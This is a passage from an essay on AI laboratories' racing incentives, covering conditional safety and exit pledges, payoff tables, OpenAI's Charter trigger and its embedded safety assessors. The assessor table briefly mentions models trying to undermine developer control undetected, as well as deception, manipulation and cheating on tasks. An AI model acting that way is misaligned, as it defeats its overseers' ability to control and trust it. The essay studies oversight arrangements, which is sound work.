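| One pledges, 15% share | Pledger 21.7, rival 22.9 | 24.3 |
| Both pledge, 15% share | 24.5 each | 24.0 |

With a stake of 7, a laboratory that pledges alone loses 3.2. If its rival has already pledged, it gets 28.4 by not pledging and 23.5 by pledging. Neither would therefore pledge on its own, although both would gain if both did. A pledge that binds only if the rival also pledges lets either laboratory make the offer without the risk of being the only one bound.

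*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) lets two players make voluntary commitments that depend on each other's commitments, defined so that two promises can't each wait on the other. The players can then reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. But the theorem assumes that commitments bind, and it doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

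An outcome that is good for both laboratories may not be good for anyone else. Total effort in the table is highest, at 33, when both pledge with a stake of 7. Adding the 15% share slightly raises the laboratories' payoffs and brings total effort below its level with no pledge. On these numbers, reciprocal pledges benefit the public only if they include the share.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, apply the same idea to safety. Two teams race over many rounds. A careful team pays a small cost each round. In their main example, a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose that chance is 60% and the final prize is so large that the other costs hardly matter. The payoffs per round, as shares of the prize, are then:

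| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is careless | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A careless team gets 0.6 against a careful one because it has a 40% chance of keeping the prize and finishes 1.5 times as fast. Each team gets more by being careless whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer to be careful together. A team that promises to be careful regardless gets nothing against a careless rival, while one that promises to be careful only if its rival promises too gets 0.3, the same as the rival.

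The teams in this model copy whatever has worked for others. With these payoffs, unconditional care wins out over carelessness only if the chance of disaster is above 78%. Conditional care wins out over open refusal above 33%, the same point at which care becomes better for the two teams together. Below that, teams can decline to sign and accept the risk. So nobody has to know the level of danger in advance, which Han and colleagues see as an advantage over punishing every risky team.

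Some teams may sign the pledge and then cheat. In the model, the betrayed partner can slow the cheating team down, but this slows the partner too. When the partner loses as much speed as the cheating team does, some cheating persists. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, so it leaves out the danger that matters most for AGI, which is harm to others.

An exit pledge is harder to enforce than a safety pledge. Under a safety pledge, each laboratory shows in every round whether it is being careful, and its rival can punish a violation in the next round. An exit pledge applies only once, near the end of the race, and only to the laboratory that has fallen behind. By then, the rival's matching promise gives that laboratory almost no benefit, because the rival will probably never have to keep it. Making the pledge mutual therefore answers the objection that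 a one-sided pledge is unfair to the laboratory that makes it, but the trailing laboratory is still as tempted to stay in the race as it would be under a one-sided pledge.

Patell and Guest add that a promise may fail because the leaders who sincerely made it leave, or want different things once great power is within reach. Reciprocity doesn't help with that either.

The number of laboratories also matters. A promise that binds only if everyone signs gives any single laboratory a veto, as the windfall clause does. Two laboratories can make a promise without the rest, but the others remain free to race. Mutual safety promises have one practical advantage over mutual exit pledges, since no one has to agree on who is ahead.

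### An outside judge

Under the Charter, OpenAI itself judges its rivals. In September 2026, leading laboratories began offering outsiders a much closer view of their work. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down alone, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

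Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees and to let them work inside the company. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord described earlier followed later that month. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). These measures concern how a company manages its own risks, and a company could satisfy all of them however close it was to AGI.

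OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November, though outside evaluators had tested its models for years. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the scope of the work, on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the accord. The four organisations have different tasks:

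| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |

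None of these tasks measures how close OpenAI is to AGI. Some of the assessors might be able to judge this, since OpenAI says they can see model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and training data where their work requires it. METR is studying the company's largest run of its kind, which is probably a better guide to its progress than any public ranking.

But the access has limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can study only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can withhold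 information to protect its security or intellectual property, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

To judge whether the trigger has been met, one organisation would need similar access to both companies and permission to announce which was ahead. These projects don't provide that access, so an assessor inside OpenAI can't see Anthropic's unreleased models. Under the current arrangement, OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, and a company's distance from AGI is probably among the last things it would want to publish.

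The judge could announce only that a rival has reached the trigger, instead of publishing a ranking. This would reveal much less about who is level with whom. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such openness can make a close race more dangerous when small leads decide it.

The embedded assessments are more useful for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, because they examine how models behave inside the company, which is much better evidence than a published policy. But OpenAI would need the results for its rivals, and a strict judge might decide that none of them qualified. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On a strict reading of the Charter, that could excuse OpenAI from helping anyone.

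Under a reciprocal pledge, OpenAI would also have to qualify. California sued the company in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety and cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A rival could cite the lawsuit as a reason not to help OpenAI.

A perfect judge would only make the pledge's effects stronger, whether good or bad. In the earlier example, OpenAI had a 60% chance of accepting each of three claims, so it quit 22% of the time. If a judge settled how far each company had come and what counted as AGI, OpenAI would decide only whether the rival deserved help and would quit 60% of the time. Total effort in the race to the trigger would then be about 27 with a stake of 7 and 20 with a stake of 40, compared with 25 without a pledge. A company that adds a judge without raising the assistant's stake would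 therefore make its rivals race harder.

A judge also could not make OpenAI quit. An unpaid pledger that cared only about money would still lose 7 by leaving, no matter who announced that the trigger had been met. But OpenAI could no longer claim that it was unclear who was ahead, and its staff, its nonprofit's board and the attorneys general could all see if it refused to quit.
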